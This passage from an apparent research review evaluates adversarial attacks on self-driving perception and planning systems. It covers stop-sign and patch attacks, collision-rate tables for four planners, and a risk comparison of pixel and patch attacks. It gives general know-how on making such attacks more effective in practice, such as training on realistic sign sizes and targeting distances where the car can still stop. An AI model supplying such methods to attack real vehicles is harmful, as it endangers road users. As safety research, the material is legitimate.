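The camera sees the sign small far more often than large, but earlier attacks were trained on all sizes equally. The team used the realistic distribution of sizes and left out distances too short for the car to stop. The average rate of stop-sign violations rose from zero to about 70%. A moderate success rate at distances where the car could still stop did more harm than a high one at other distances. For one attack on YOLOv5 at 35 miles per hour, the violation rate rose from 0% to 100%, while the share of frames in which the attack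 succeeded rose only from 41.0% to 62.3%.

The results also depend on the car. With gentler braking, which has to start earlier, the original version of that attack caused violations in 20% of runs under Apollo's tracking settings and 50% under those of Autoware, another driving system, though each figure comes from only ten runs. A patterned T-shirt that hides its wearer from detectors led to collisions in 47% of runs on average, even before the redesign. A full driving system therefore filters out some recognition errors, but not all. *Weighted Average Precision* (2020) also concluded that tracking makes attacks harder but doesn't prevent them.

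Some commercial cars also keep detected signs in memory, as Wang and colleagues described in their later study. In these cars, a single wrong detection can be enough to store a false sign, so the error can persist after the detection ends.

*Beyond Crash* (2026) argues for judging attacks by how the vehicle drives instead of by accuracy on single frames. *Off the Rails* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues, 2026) partly does this by comparing a pixel attack and a simulated patch by the collisions they would cause. It tests four planners, which are networks that turn camera images directly into a path for the car. Each planner scores a fixed list of possible paths and picks the highest-scoring one with no separate safety check afterwards, so a small change in the scores can switch the car from a safe path to a dangerous one.

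The pixel attack changed the front camera's image by at most 8 levels out of 255. The patch covered half of another vehicle's outline in the image, and the same patch had to work in every scene. The table gives the share of scenarios with an at-fault collision before and after each attack.

| Planner | Pixel attack | Patch |
|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.0% to 38.4% | 1.3% to 13.6% |
| GTRS-DP | 11.3% to 50.7% | 9.3% to 10.7% |
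| GTRS-Aug | 9.5% to 45.0% | 2.6% to 9.1% |
| GTRS-Dense | 7.9% to 25.8% | 0.7% to 2.9% |

The pixel attack did more harm every time, partly because it could adapt to each image. But computing each change took one or two seconds, which is too slow for live video. The benchmark uses recorded drives and doesn't let other vehicles react, so it can't show whether a car would recover in the next frame. Bouzidi and colleagues also assume full knowledge of the planner for both attacks, and they never printed the patch.

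Their results also show that a success rate can be misleading. By their measure, the adversarial patch succeeded against GTRS-DP 61% of the time and a patch of random colours succeeded 55% of the time, but neither changed the collision rate by more than 1.4 percentage points.

The increase in collision rate can replace success and harm in the four-part formula. For DiffusionDrive, the pixel attack raised the collision rate by about 37 percentage points and the patch raised it by about 12. If both attacks were equally likely to be detected and their collisions were equally severe, the patch would be the greater risk if people used it more than about three times as often as the pixel attack. For GTRS-DP, they would have to use the patch more than about 29 times as often.
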